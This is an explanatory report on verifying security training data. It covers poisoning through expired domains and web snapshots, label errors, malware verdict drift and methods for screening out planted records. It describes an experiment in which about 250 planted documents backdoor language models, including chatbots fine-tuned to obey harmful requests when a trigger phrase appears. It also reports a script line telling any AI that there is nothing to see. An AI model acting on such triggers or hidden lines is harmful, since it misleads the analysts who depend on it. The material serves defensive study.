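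Not every expired domain is for sale, but at 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control over at least 0.01 per cent of each dataset. For LAION-400M, which has about 408 million images, that is about 40,000 images, far more than some attacks need. For $1,000, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.01 to 0.61 per cent, depending on the dataset, according to the paper's table (its text gives 0.02 to 0.79). COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so on the day it was released, about 0.1 per cent of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

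Carlini and colleagues bought some of the domains to find out whether anyone still downloaded these old lists. They logged each request, returned an error message, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that someone had already carried out such an attack and found none. The one suspicious domain in the older dataset they examined belonged to a speculator showing advertisements.

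Harmless changes are much more common. Within a year of LAION-400M's release, about 183 million of its images, nearly half of the total, differed measurably from the originals. Many websites resize or re-encode their pictures, and some replace them.

Carlini and colleagues propose that the maintainer publish a hash of each image as first collected, so that the download software can discard any image whose hash doesn't match. This stops the attack but also loses a lot of good data. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched the originals. A strict check would leave a team with a third of the dataset. A comparison designed to ignore small changes would keep more images, but an attacker could craft a harmful one to pass it.

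If a maintainer adds hashes years after making the list and has no original copies, an image that changed in the meantime will pass every later check.

Two of the ten datasets already came with hashes, but most of their download scripts didn't check them. Six more added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers, and the most popular download tool now has an option to check them. The three later datasets were released without hashes. Public Domain 12M avoids the problem by storing the images themselves.

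Some image datasets are still distributed as lists of links, without the images themselves. *Theia* (2026) describes how a team rebuilt part of one, Incidents1M, which lists addresses and labels for pictures of disasters and accidents. The team's software replaced each dead link with another from the list until it had 100,000 intact images, checking that each file was complete and wasn't an error page saved under an image's name. This procedure couldn't show whether a picture was the one the original annotators had labelled, and a second team repeating it a few months later would probably get a different set.

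Missing images alone can make results hard to reproduce. For *Embedding Geometries of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024), researchers could download less than 90 per cent of the images in a published list, and their models came close to the reference results but did not match them. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports that the images that failed to download were not quite a random sample, since they tended to be slightly larger than the rest and to contain more faces. The missing images' captions remained in the list, including some that mention invoices, credit cards or social security numbers.

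### Stored copies of the web

Two teams that download the same release of a stored crawl, such as Common Crawl's, get the same pages. The crawl also preserves whatever was on each page when it was copied. Wikipedia's editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but a copy made before they do keeps the vandalised text. Carlini and colleagues estimated that a well-timed attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5 per cent of the articles in a copy of the English Wikipedia. They expected the real figure to be lower, since Wikipedia limits rapid editing and bans offenders.

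Wikipedia could reduce the risk by holding each copy for a day and applying its editors' corrections before release. The researchers estimate that editors undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90 per cent within a day. The web as a whole has no comparable remedy, because most sites have no editors looking for vandalism and nobody holds a trusted original.

### Machine-generated data and other companies' models

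Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. In the 2023 audit, datasets of such text made up 46 per cent of the datasets restricted to non-commercial or academic use and less than 14 per cent of the rest, or roughly a fifth overall. The bank could ask a language model for 5,000 phishing emails to add to its training set. The label "phishing" would be correct for every email, and analysts could read them all. But how closely the emails resembled those that criminals send would depend partly on the generating model's own training data, which the bank can't see.

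The rights to use the data are also uncertain. OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' output to develop competing models, and those terms made up 12 per cent of the licences in the audit. Lawyers disagree about whether the terms bind someone who only downloaded the output from a third party.

Gary McGraw, founder of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, is more concerned about what he calls recursive pollution. He told CSO Online that a model produces something false, somebody publishes it, and a later model learns from it and adds more errors. Crawled text may therefore include machine-generated text that nobody has labeled.

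With a bought model, the team has only a description of the training data. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, an image generator from 2024, Stability AI mentions little beyond "synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". The company had disclosed that earlier versions used LAION's datasets, which outsiders could examine. Researchers found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in one of them, LAION-5B, and copyright holders sued both Stability AI and LAION. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* suggests that this scrutiny may explain the later secrecy. If so, a buyer who compares models by their known faults will favour the developers who disclose least.

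A team can download a model and still be unable to see its training data. Anyone can obtain and run Meta's Llama models, for example, but Meta does not release the data it trained them on, as *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) observes.

### Whether attackers can reach training data

He et al. doubt that attackers can reach training data as easily as researchers tend to assume. Most of the published attacks on language models that they reviewed rest on the assumption that the attacker can add or alter examples. They argue that developers keep their data private because it is valuable, filter crawled text for unsafe and low-quality content, and supervise the people who write and rate the examples used after pre-training. Fine-tuning sets are usually small enough for their owners to control. Later stages of training may also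 weaken anything an attacker planted earlier, although NIST cites research in which planted behaviour survived fine-tuning.

Grosse and colleagues provide some support for this view. In a review they used, 13 of 16 poisoning studies assumed that the attacker could alter 10 to 30 per cent of the training data. Few practitioners took that share of their data from public sources, and most took either less or much more.

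The opposing argument is that an attacker can influence data without touching the developer's copy. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines text that people place on web pages they don't own, such as public comments. It estimates that such text has a 0.15 per cent chance of inclusion across Common Crawl. That could affect more documents than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3, an open training corpus that is 0.067 per cent Wikipedia. He et al. themselves name web crawling as a weak point and call for more evidence of how attackers could insert data.

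Some people are already trying to poison training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) studies publicly available tools that generate corrupted text or code for AI companies' crawlers to collect, including one that uploads faulty code to GitHub. Opponents of AI disagree about whether the output reaches training data. In the online discussions the study examined, participants doubted that it does in four threads and asserted that it does in one. CSO Online's *The democratization of AI data poisoning and how to protect your organization* (2026) argues that poisoning a model no longer takes expertise or privileged access, now that a few hundred documents can be enough.

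Lee considers all this less urgent for most companies than the state of their own records. He calls stale and conflicting data "pollution", which McGraw says differs from poisoning only in intent. Lee also says that most known examples of poisoning are demonstrations by researchers. That is hard to reconcile with IO's survey, in which a quarter of firms reported a poisoning attack, unless many of them counted failed attempts or mistook ordinary errors for attacks.

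Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike disagrees, and told CSO Online that his company had caught data poisoning in the wild. In his example, an attacker had hidden a line in a malicious script telling any AI that there was nothing to see, in case an analyst asked one to explain the script. This attack targets a finished model's input and does not change its training data.

These positions concern different data, so they conflict less than they seem to. He and colleagues mostly describe the data large developers hold after collecting and cleaning it, their critics describe the web before anyone collects it, and Lee describes a company's internal files. At the bank, Lee's advice fits the phishing filter best, since outdated records and hurried labels are probably the most common faults in its data, even though criminals write some of the emails. The argument about the open web matters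 most for the licensed language model, because the bank can't inspect the crawled pages or confirm that the developer's filters worked.

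## Checking whether the records are accurate

The bank can check the accuracy of only the data it holds, which are the 20,000 emails that train its phishing filter and the threat feed it bought. To do this, someone has to compare each record with something outside the file. Whether a suitable comparison is available, and how much work it takes, varies widely between kinds of security data.

### What to compare a record with

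The quickest way to check the payroll email is to compare it with a second source. The contract might give the supplier's real web address, and if the link in the email leads somewhere else, the email is probably phishing. The second source has to be independent, though, because two threat feeds that list the same malicious address may both have copied it from a third.

Without a second source, an experienced analyst can open the link on an isolated machine and decide. A cautious team has two analysts do this separately. *FRUGAL* (2021), a study of data about software, describes a common arrangement, in which the team measures the labellers' agreement with a kappa statistic and a skilled third person settles the disputes. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

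κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of emails on which the analysts agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each had handed out the same proportion of labels at random. If both call a fifth of the emails phishing, luck alone would produce 68 per cent agreement (0.8² + 0.2²), so 95 per cent agreement gives a kappa of 0.84. A high kappa means that the analysts apply the same standard, but they could both be wrong, for instance if both believe the supplier has just changed its address.

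The bank could also wait to see what happens. If the real supplier calls a month later to say it never sent the email, the bank will know the email was fake. But if the filter blocked the email, there may never be an outcome to check, because nobody clicked on the link.

Some security data can be verified immediately. For example, a working exploit proves that the flaw it attacks is real. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) contrasts this with logs of what AI coding agents do, which are easy to produce but contain nothing to show that an action was unsafe. One research team had to label 500 steps by hand before it could build a detector. In a newer collection of 355,000 tool calls, AI models judged the security of the sessions, so anyone relying on those labels also has to consider how accurate the models' judgments were.

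### Using a model to find doubtful labels

Reviewing every record is expensive, but software can suggest which ones to review first. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a method for doing this that works with almost any classifier and needs only the data and its existing labels.

The team first needs a prediction for each email from a model that was not trained on it, since a model tends to reproduce the labels it was trained on. The team can split the emails into four parts, train a model on three, predict labels for the fourth, and repeat until every email has a prediction. Each prediction is a pair of probabilities, such as 0.93 for "phishing" and 0.07 for "harmless".

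Next, the team sets a threshold for each class. The threshold for class j is the average probability of j that the model gives to the examples already labelled j:

tⱼ = (1/nⱼ) × Σ p(j; x), summed over the nⱼ examples x labelled j.

Suppose the threshold is 0.90 for "harmless" and 0.85 for "phishing". Separate thresholds matter because models are often more confident about one class than another, and a single threshold would then assign too many examples to the class with higher confidence.

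The software then counts the emails that reach a threshold. An email labelled "harmless" with a 0.93 probability of phishing is above the phishing threshold, so it counts as a likely mistake. An email at 0.60 for phishing and 0.40 for harmless reaches neither threshold, so the software leaves it out. With more than two classes, an example may pass several thresholds, and the software picks the most probable of those classes. The bank's counts might look like this.

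| Existing label | Probably harmless | Probably phishing | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (16,000 emails) | 14,700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Phishing (4,000 emails) | 70 | 3,430 | 500 |

Scaling each row up to include the uncounted emails gives the estimated number of errors. Of the 15,000 counted emails labelled "harmless", 300 (2 per cent) are probably phishing, which scales up to 320 of the full 16,000. The same calculation for the other row gives 80, for an estimated total of 400 wrong labels. Reviewers can start with the emails for which the model's scores most strongly favour the other label.

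Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this procedure finds every wrong label and flags no correct ones. Roughly, each predicted probability must fall on the correct side of its threshold, and each label must be more likely to appear on examples that truly belong to its class than on examples of any other class. They also assume that the chance of a mistake depends only on an example's true class. An analyst who mislabels one phishing email in fifty through tiredness fits this assumption fairly well. If the analysts always mistake fake payroll emails for real ones, the assumption fails, and the model may learn the same mistake. Its predictions would then match the wrong labels, so the software would not flag them.

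### An audit of ten test sets

Researchers test trained models on labelled collections of data, and usually assume that the labels are right. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used confident learning to look for wrong labels in ten well-known collections of images, text and audio. They estimated that at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong on average, ranging from 0.15 per cent for a set of handwritten digits to about 10 per cent for a set of quick drawings.

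To check the flags, the researchers showed each flagged item to five paid online workers. For the two largest sets, they used a random sample of the flagged items. The workers chose between the existing label, the model's suggestion, both and neither. If fewer than three of the five chose the existing label alone, the item counted as an error. On average the workers confirmed 51 per cent of the flags, but they confirmed 15 per cent for the digits and 90 per cent for the audio clips. In a set of 25,000 film reviews, slightly larger than the bank's phishing set, the software flagged 1,310 and the workers confirmed 725. A team that deleted everything flagged would therefore lose many good examples.

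The software also misses errors. Experts reviewed 1,934 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, including some that the software had not flagged. They spent 67 seconds on each image, compared with 5 seconds for the online workers, and looked up unfamiliar categories. They judged 41 per cent of the flagged images and 16 per cent of the unflagged ones to be mislabelled. Since 89 per cent of ImageNet's images were unflagged, the researchers raised their estimate of its error rate from 6 per cent to nearly 20 per cent. In more than half of the errors among unflagged images, the picture fitted two labels equally well, so a team that accepted either label would get a lower figure.

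*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that, on another image collection, the errors that confident learning found did not match well with those that people recognised. Confident learning is useful for deciding which records to check first, but a short list of flagged records is weak evidence that the rest are accurate.

Wrong test labels can also hide a model's faults. Researchers ranked 34 image models on the mislabelled pictures in ImageNet's test set. The model that ranked first under the original labels fell to 29th under the corrected ones, and the model in last place rose to first. Rankings on the whole test set barely changed because these pictures were a small part of it. But if the bank tests its filter on emails that the same analysts labelled, the filter can earn a high score partly by repeating their mistakes.

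### Malware verdicts that change

Few analysts have time to take apart thousands of suspicious programs, so many researchers get their labels from VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through more than 70 security companies' scanners. The scanners often disagree. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues surveyed 115 papers that used the service. In 50 of them, a file counted as malicious if even one scanner flagged it, and 104 of the papers used scan results from a single point in time.

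Zhu and colleagues then had 65 scanners recheck 14,423 new files every day for more than a year. After day 50, all the verdicts stayed the same for only 9 per cent of the files. More than half of the changes were reversed the next day. Software updates were the main cause of changes overall, but about 15 per cent came from the same version of a scanner giving a different verdict. Verdicts on Android apps are similarly unstable. *Maat* (2020) found that almost 85 per cent of the apps in one dataset had at least one changed verdict between two dates.

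Neither waiting nor choosing reputable scanners guarantees a stable label. The nine scanners that earlier researchers had trusted were also slow to reach stable verdicts. Requiring several scanners to agree makes the final label more stable, because the label rarely changes when one scanner changes its verdict. However, some scanners' verdicts were strongly correlated, so ten matching verdicts may be equivalent to far fewer than ten independent ones.

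Stable verdicts can also be wrong. To test whether they were correct, the researchers needed files they could classify without relying on scanners. They disguised known ransomware, ran each new version to confirm that it still did damage, and added harmless programs for comparison. Calling a file malicious when at least a set number of scanners flagged it usually gave the right answer, for thresholds between two and fifteen. The rule worked much less well on harmless programs disguised with the same tools, which legitimate companies also use to protect their code.

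### Errors in a well-known network dataset

Labels for network traffic can come from a person who examines each record, from a detection tool, or from a schedule. *Survey of Network Intrusion Detection Methods* (2020) describes the last method, in which researchers launch attacks at known times and label the traffic by its timestamps. This takes little work and should label every attack, though the traffic is artificial.

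CICIDS2017 is a set of more than 2.8 million traffic records from a simulated network. Its creators labelled a connection as an attack if it ran between the attacker's and the victim's addresses during a scheduled attack period. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen re-examined the raw traffic and found that many of these connections carried no data from the attacker. The attack software had tried something and failed, so the records showed no attack.

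Engelen and colleagues also found a fault in the program that turned raw traffic into records. It treated a connection as finished once one side had closed it, before the other side had done so. The leftover packets became separate, almost meaningless records, which made up about a quarter of the dataset. The fault could also reverse the direction of later records, which risked labelling attacks as harmless. The researchers rebuilt or relabelled more than 20 per cent of the traffic. Earlier users had generally taken their models' high scores as confirmation that the data was sound.

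Even this correction was incomplete. Lanvin and colleagues made a second one, fixing mislabelled port scans (probes for open entry points) and duplicated traffic, according to *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024). Their own paper, *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset*, remarks that practitioners often treat labels as the truth and rarely verify them. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) started from corrected data and still had to remove exact duplicates and records with conflicting labels. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists similar complaints from users of both CICIDS2017 and its larger 2018 successor.

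Researchers found these errors because the raw traffic was public and several teams had reason to study it. Few outsiders, if any, will examine the bank's emails. Money is another obstacle. *Towards a better labeling process for network security datasets* (2023) estimates that labelling network data takes at least as long as generating it, which doubles the cost of a dataset.

### How threat-intelligence experts judge quality

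The best evidence of how professionals check the purchased feed comes from *The “Big Beast to Tackle”* (Geras and Schreck, 2024). In 2022, the researchers interviewed 25 people with more than five years' experience of threat intelligence, many of them from national response teams and large companies. The researchers had expected the more mature organisations to have well-established procedures for checking quality, but most did not.

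Only four of the 25 did nothing to check or improve incoming data. Thirteen vetted it, for example by comparing it with lists of known false alarms, looking it up in VirusTotal or running suspected malware in isolation. Three looked for overlap between feeds. Three used a formula to retire old entries, because an address that served malware last year may be harmless now.

Others relied on judgement. Six mentioned experience or gut feeling, and one thought that gut feeling was "honestly maybe better than creating a whole bunch of metrics". Six relied mainly on the source's reputation, though three of these wanted further checks even on a trusted source. One would act on controversial news only after three sources had confirmed it. Another admitted that he and a colleague sometimes judged the same material differently.

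Lack of time and money were the main reasons for not measuring quality more formally, followed by the difficulty of doing it. Some experts also doubted that it was worth the effort, since information only had to be credible enough to act on. How accurate the data had to be depended on its use. A system that blocks addresses automatically needs very accurate data, while an investigator may find even a poor lead useful. Training data partly resembles both cases, because a single doubtful entry usually does little harm, but a model can learn a repeated error as a rule.

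Two professionals could therefore disagree about whether they had verified the same feed. One might have looked up every entry in VirusTotal, and the other might know and trust the supplier. Neither would necessarily know whether a particular address was malicious. The first would also be relying on verdicts that Zhu and colleagues found to be changing and correlated.

Attackers make the comparison harder by imitating normal work. *Half of threat hunters say bad data is their biggest problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a SANS survey of people who search networks for intruders that automatic defences have missed. Most respondents had seen government-backed attackers use a company's own administrative tools instead of malware. The log entry looks much the same whether an administrator or an intruder ran the tool, so an analyst needs to know what is normal for that account before labelling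 the entry.

In the same survey, 50 per cent named data quality or quantity as their biggest barrier, ahead of skilled staff (45 per cent) and budget (42 per cent). This category covers both inaccurate and missing data, and many of the complaints were about gaps in logs. The complaints also concern the data people search, which may never be used to train a model. Only 40 per cent of teams formally measured whether their searches worked, down from 64 per cent in 2024. Many teams would therefore struggle to show how much poor data had affected their results.

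People's jobs may affect how many errors they see. *2026 State of Data Integrity and AI Readiness* (2026), a survey by the US business school Drexel LeBow and the data-software company Precisely, found that 38 per cent of 505 data leaders named data quality as their biggest data integrity problem. The figure was 64 per cent a year earlier, when the survey included hands-on staff. The share who considered their data ready for AI rose from 12 to 87 per cent. The earlier respondents also came from smaller companies, so seniority may not explain the whole difference. Still, an engineer who corrects records every day probably has a better idea of how many are wrong than a director who sees a summary.

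### What a full review would cost the bank

The bank can't cut the cost by having online workers label its emails. *Maximizing Information Gain in Privacy-Aware Active Learning of Email Anomalies* (2024) explains that this would leak confidential data on a large scale, and that people without security expertise couldn't label the emails well. Hiring enough analysts is also too expensive, even with outside contractors.

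Published labelling times vary widely. For *Cross-project Classification of Security-related Requirements* (2020), one researcher relabelled 3,003 software requirements in about 15 hours, or about 18 seconds each. *FRUGAL* cites a project that labelled 22,500 software changes in 175 hours, or about 28 seconds each including cross-checks. Labelling security flaws in code takes much longer. *Data Preparation for Software Vulnerability Prediction* (2021) cites one dataset that took 600 hours, and an estimate that a reviewer covers about 500 lines of code an hour.

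Suppose that a phishing judgement takes two minutes, since the analyst may have to examine a link or look up a sender. Two analysts judge each email separately. When they disagree, a senior colleague spends ten minutes on the tie-break. For n emails and a disagreement rate of d, the hours needed are

n × (2 × 2 + 10 × d) / 60.

With 20,000 emails and disagreement on 5 per cent, this comes to 1,500 hours, most of one person's working year. The table uses an assumed cost of $80 an hour.

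| What the bank reviews | Disagreement | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20,000 emails | 5% | 1,500 | $120,000 |
| All 20,000 emails | 23%, as among the ImageNet experts | 2,100 | $168,000 |
| 1,000 emails flagged by confident learning | 23% | 105 | $8,400 |
| A random sample of 500 | 5% | 38 | $3,000 |

For $3,000, the bank would learn roughly how many labels are wrong. If the sample contained ten errors, the true error rate would probably be between 1 and 4 per cent. The bank would still not know which of the other 19,500 labels to fix, and the sample could easily miss a few emails that an attacker had planted. Reviewing the flagged emails would correct many of the errors for a small fraction of the full cost, but on ImageNet the flagged items included less than a third of the errors.

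A large bank could afford the full review, though the expense would be hard to justify for one filter. A small firm would probably settle for the sample. A full review of the threat feed is not feasible even for the bank. If the feed added 5,000 entries a day and each took ten minutes to investigate, the bank would need about 100 analysts working on nothing else. It isn't surprising that some of Geras and Schreck's experts fell back on reputation and gut feeling.

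### When experts cannot tell

All of this assumes that a person with enough skill and time will get the answer right, but evidence from chemistry suggests otherwise. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* (Reeves-McLaren, 2026) cites a blind survey in which 250 scientists tried to tell real microscope images of materials from AI-generated ones. They were right 40 to 51 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Making a convincing fake took less than an hour with commercially available tools.

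Adding more reviewers would not have helped much, because the images apparently gave the scientists too little information. In their own work, they could have asked for the sample or repeated the measurement.

Experts can also disagree about genuine data. Reeves-McLaren describes an exercise in which 61 laboratories calculated the surface areas of porous materials from identical measurements. For one material, the highest answer was more than five times the lowest.

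His remedy for fabrication is to keep the raw file from the instrument. A finished chart may be just two columns of numbers, which anyone can invent. The raw file also records the time, the detector and many settings that have to be consistent with one another, so a forger would need detailed knowledge of that machine on that day. Keeping the raw file makes forgery harder but not impossible, and it doesn't settle how to interpret a real measurement.

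An analyst who receives only the text of an email is in a similar position to those scientists. Fraudsters can now write a payroll request as fluent as a real one, so the analyst may not be able to tell them apart by the wording. The original message includes a record of the servers it passed through, and the bank's own mail server keeps a log, which the sender can't edit, of when the message arrived and from where. The bank can check these records for emails it received itself, but not for phishing examples that a supplier delivers as plain text.

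## Finding records that were planted on purpose

Even an analyst who judges every email correctly has to open a planted one to catch it, and an attacker may not need to plant many. The best evidence on how many is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes.

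### An experiment with 72 models

Earlier research mostly assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. Larger models train on more text, so under that assumption the attacker has to plant more of it as models grow, which soon becomes unrealistic. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough regardless of model size.

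The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The usual amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

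The planted behaviour was harmless. If the attack worked, the model wrote gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in the prompt, and wrote normally otherwise. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it straight after pre-training. They gave each model ordinary passages to continue, with and without the phrase, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is. For a text of N tokens, it is

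exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that a language model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because at that point the text was noticeably worse.

With 250 planted documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's. The backdoor also worked after the models had trained on a similar number of planted documents, regardless of how much clean text came in between.

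Two further experiments had similar results. In one, the researchers continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a certain phrase. The number of planted examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data. In the other, they fine-tuned two chatbots so that a phrase made them comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. For one of these, Meta's Llama 3.1, varying the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. A team that fine-tunes a model therefore can't assume that adding more clean data will cancel the effect of a few planted examples.

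The figure of 250 may not apply to every model or attack. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, compared with 520 billion in NIST's example, and gibberish is easy to teach. Anthropic writes that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and that earlier work found it harder to make models write insecure code or ignore their safeguards. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training would survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. When they continued training the German-switching models on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened.

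Anthropic adds that attackers find it harder to get any document into a developer's training set than to produce enough documents. He and colleagues raised a similar objection. The bank's phishing filter is also a different kind of model, and nobody has measured how many planted emails would corrupt it. Still, 250 is a reasonable number to plan around, because it comes from an experiment, while earlier percentages were mostly assumptions.

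### The odds of opening one

Suppose that a share p of the records is planted, and a reviewer opens one at random. The chance that it is clean is 1 − p. The chance that n records in a row are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of meeting at least one planted record is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one planted record, a reviewer must open n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) records, where p is the share of records that are planted. When p is small, n is very close to 3/p, so if one record in 1,000 is planted, the reviewer must open about 3,000.

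If an attacker planted 250 of the bank's 20,000 emails, p would be 1.25 per cent and the team would need about 240 random checks, which would take four hours at a minute each. If the same number were hidden among the billion documents used to train the licensed language model, the developer would need about 12 million checks. Those would take 200,000 hours, more than a century of one person's working time.

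| Dataset with 250 planted records | Share planted | Checks for a 95% chance | Hours at a minute each | Cost at $80 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 emails | 1.25% | 240 | 4 | $320 |
| 1 million feed entries | 0.025% | 12,000 | 200 | $16,000 |
| 1 billion documents | 0.000025% | 12 million | 200,000 | $16 million |

The middle row represents about 200 days of the bank's threat feed, at the 5,000 entries a day assumed earlier. Reviewing a feed entry would probably take more than a minute, and at ten minutes each the review would take 2,000 hours.

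Two people could follow this procedure equally carefully and reach opposite conclusions about whether it is feasible. The bank's analyst could finish in a morning, while her counterpart at the model's developer could employ a hundred reviewers for a year and still fall slightly short. But the analyst would need more time if the attacker had planted fewer emails. If there were only 20, she would need about 3,000 checks, or 50 hours.

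Finding one planted record is also much easier than removing them all. On average, 240 checks would find three of the 250 planted emails and leave 247 in the set. A team may not have to find every one, because the attack Souly tested failed with 100 documents. If the same threshold applied to the filter, the bank would have to find 150 planted emails, which means opening about 12,000 emails, or 200 hours of work. For the billion documents, it would mean opening 600 million.

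All these figures assume that a reviewer recognises a planted record on sight. If she recognises only a fraction q of them, the formula becomes

P = 1 − (1 − p × q)ⁿ,

and the number of checks grows by a factor of about 1/q. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite an experiment by Zeng and colleagues in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 kinds of attack. They missed more than 86 per cent of the planted images that had correct labels and subtly altered content. If the bank's analysts did as badly, they would need about 1,700 checks instead of 240, and the developer would need about 86 million. Emails are not images, so the true rate could be much better or worse. A team could estimate its own by slipping some known bad examples into the pile and counting how many its reviewers catch.

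### China's rule for sampling training data

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), an official standard for services offered to the public, took effect in November 2025. Its assessment method has people check at least 4,000 random items from each type of training data, such as text or images. At least 96 per cent of the items must contain no "illegal and unhealthy" information of the kinds the standard lists. The method appears in a reference appendix, while the main text requires providers to filter all their training data before using it.

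This test works well for common faults. A sample passes if no more than 160 of its documents break the rules. If 5 per cent of a developer's documents broke the rules, the sample would contain about 200 of them and would fail more than 99 times in 100. If 3 per cent did, it would contain about 120 and almost always pass. Checking the sample takes about 67 hours at a minute per document. The precision depends on the size of the sample, so the test works nearly as well for a billion documents as for a million.

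A given number of planted documents is harder to find by sampling in a larger dataset. If 250 documents in a billion were planted, a sample of 4,000 would include one of them about 0.1 per cent of the time. Even then the dataset would probably pass, since one bad item is well within the allowance. The reviewer might not count it as bad anyway, because nonsense text is not obviously illegal or unhealthy.

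The method also includes an automated check of at least 10 per cent of the data, with a pass rate of 98 per cent. A sample this large would almost certainly contain some of the planted documents, about 25 on average. But the software uses keywords and classifiers to search for forbidden content, so it would flag a planted document only if the document resembled that content.

The Standardization Administration of China's companion document, *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), addresses poisoning more directly. It recommends that providers look for poisoned data and repair or remove it. It describes both mass mislabelling that degrades a model and examples with special features that cause errors chosen by the attacker. The assessment treats the recommended steps as optional, so a provider can comply without looking for planted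 records. The document does require an assessment of the data's *zhenshixing*, a Chinese word that can mean truthfulness or authenticity.

A Chinese developer that passes these checks could fairly say that it has verified its training data to a national standard, but its security engineers could still be right to say that nobody knows whether the data is poisoned.

### What screening software assumes

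Since people cannot read a billion documents, a developer needs software to pick out suspicious ones. Software cannot recognise malice directly, so every method starts from an assumption the team already holds about its data. Han and colleagues group the methods by that assumption.

Some methods rely on the labels being correct. One, called Deep k-NN, converts each example into a list of numbers that describes its content, finds the examples with the most similar numbers, and flags the example if most of those neighbours have a different label. This suits clean-label attacks, in which the attacker alters an example's content but not its label, because the altered content places the example among neighbours with a different label. If the attacker has also changed labels, as a bank might fear a dishonest labeller would, the method loses this advantage because the neighbours' labels may be false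 too.

Other methods assume only that planted examples look unusual. They group examples by how a model processes them, or measure how far each lies from the rest, and remove the outliers. A team can use them without verifying anything first. But real data contains many harmless oddities, such as an email in a rare language, and a careful attacker can make planted records look ordinary. Zeng and colleagues tested five such criteria on a standard set of images. None reliably picked out the clean images, and several did worse than random selection against at least one attack.

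The remaining methods compare new data with a trusted base set, a small collection that the team believes to be clean. The size of this set varies widely among the published methods. Two use 100 examples, three use 1,000, and De-Pois uses a fifth of the training data by default, which is 10,000 images in a common test. When that share was reduced to 0.5 per cent, De-Pois's accuracy fell from about 0.9 to 0.7.

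A base set helps only if it is clean. Zeng and colleagues found that the performance of five base-set methods collapsed when less than 1 per cent of the base set was poisoned. For one of them, a single planted image among 100 made the results worse than a random baseline.

The bank could easily end up with a contaminated base set. If 1.25 per cent of its emails were planted and it picked 100 at random, the set would have a 72 per cent chance of including at least one planted email. Inspection would help only if the analysts recognised the planted emails. If they missed 86 per cent of them, the chance would still be 66 per cent. In a base set of 1,000, about 11 planted emails would remain after inspection, or 1.1 per cent, which is above the level at which the methods in Zeng's tests failed.

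This problem almost disappears in a huge dataset. If 250 documents in a billion were planted, a random base set of 1,000 would include any of them only about once in 4,000 tries. But 1,000 documents cannot represent everything on the web, so the software might flag legitimate text that resembles none of them.

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* that a poisoning attack that works must leave a statistical trace, and they describe a reasonably fast test that finds it more often than guessing would. On images of traffic signs, the test missed slightly more attacks than the best existing method but raised fewer false alarms. On another image set, it did slightly better on both measures.

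The proof requires that the source of the data was clean at some earlier time and that the order of the clean records doesn't matter. The bank might meet the first condition if it trusts last year's emails. The second is harder to meet because of data drift, which the test might flag as an attack. "More often than guessing" is also a weak guarantee for someone who has to decide whether to retrain a model.

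### Using a few confirmed examples

SAGE, Han and colleagues' method, needs much less verified data, but some of it has to be poisoned. In the standard set-up, an expert confirms that 20 images from the training set are clean, two from each of ten categories, and that two others are planted. The software then compares every other image with these 22.

It first converts each image into a list of 256 numbers, using a model that the researchers trained on a separate collection. For a new image x and a confirmed image j, it calculates a weight

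wⱼ = exp(τ × sim(x, j)),

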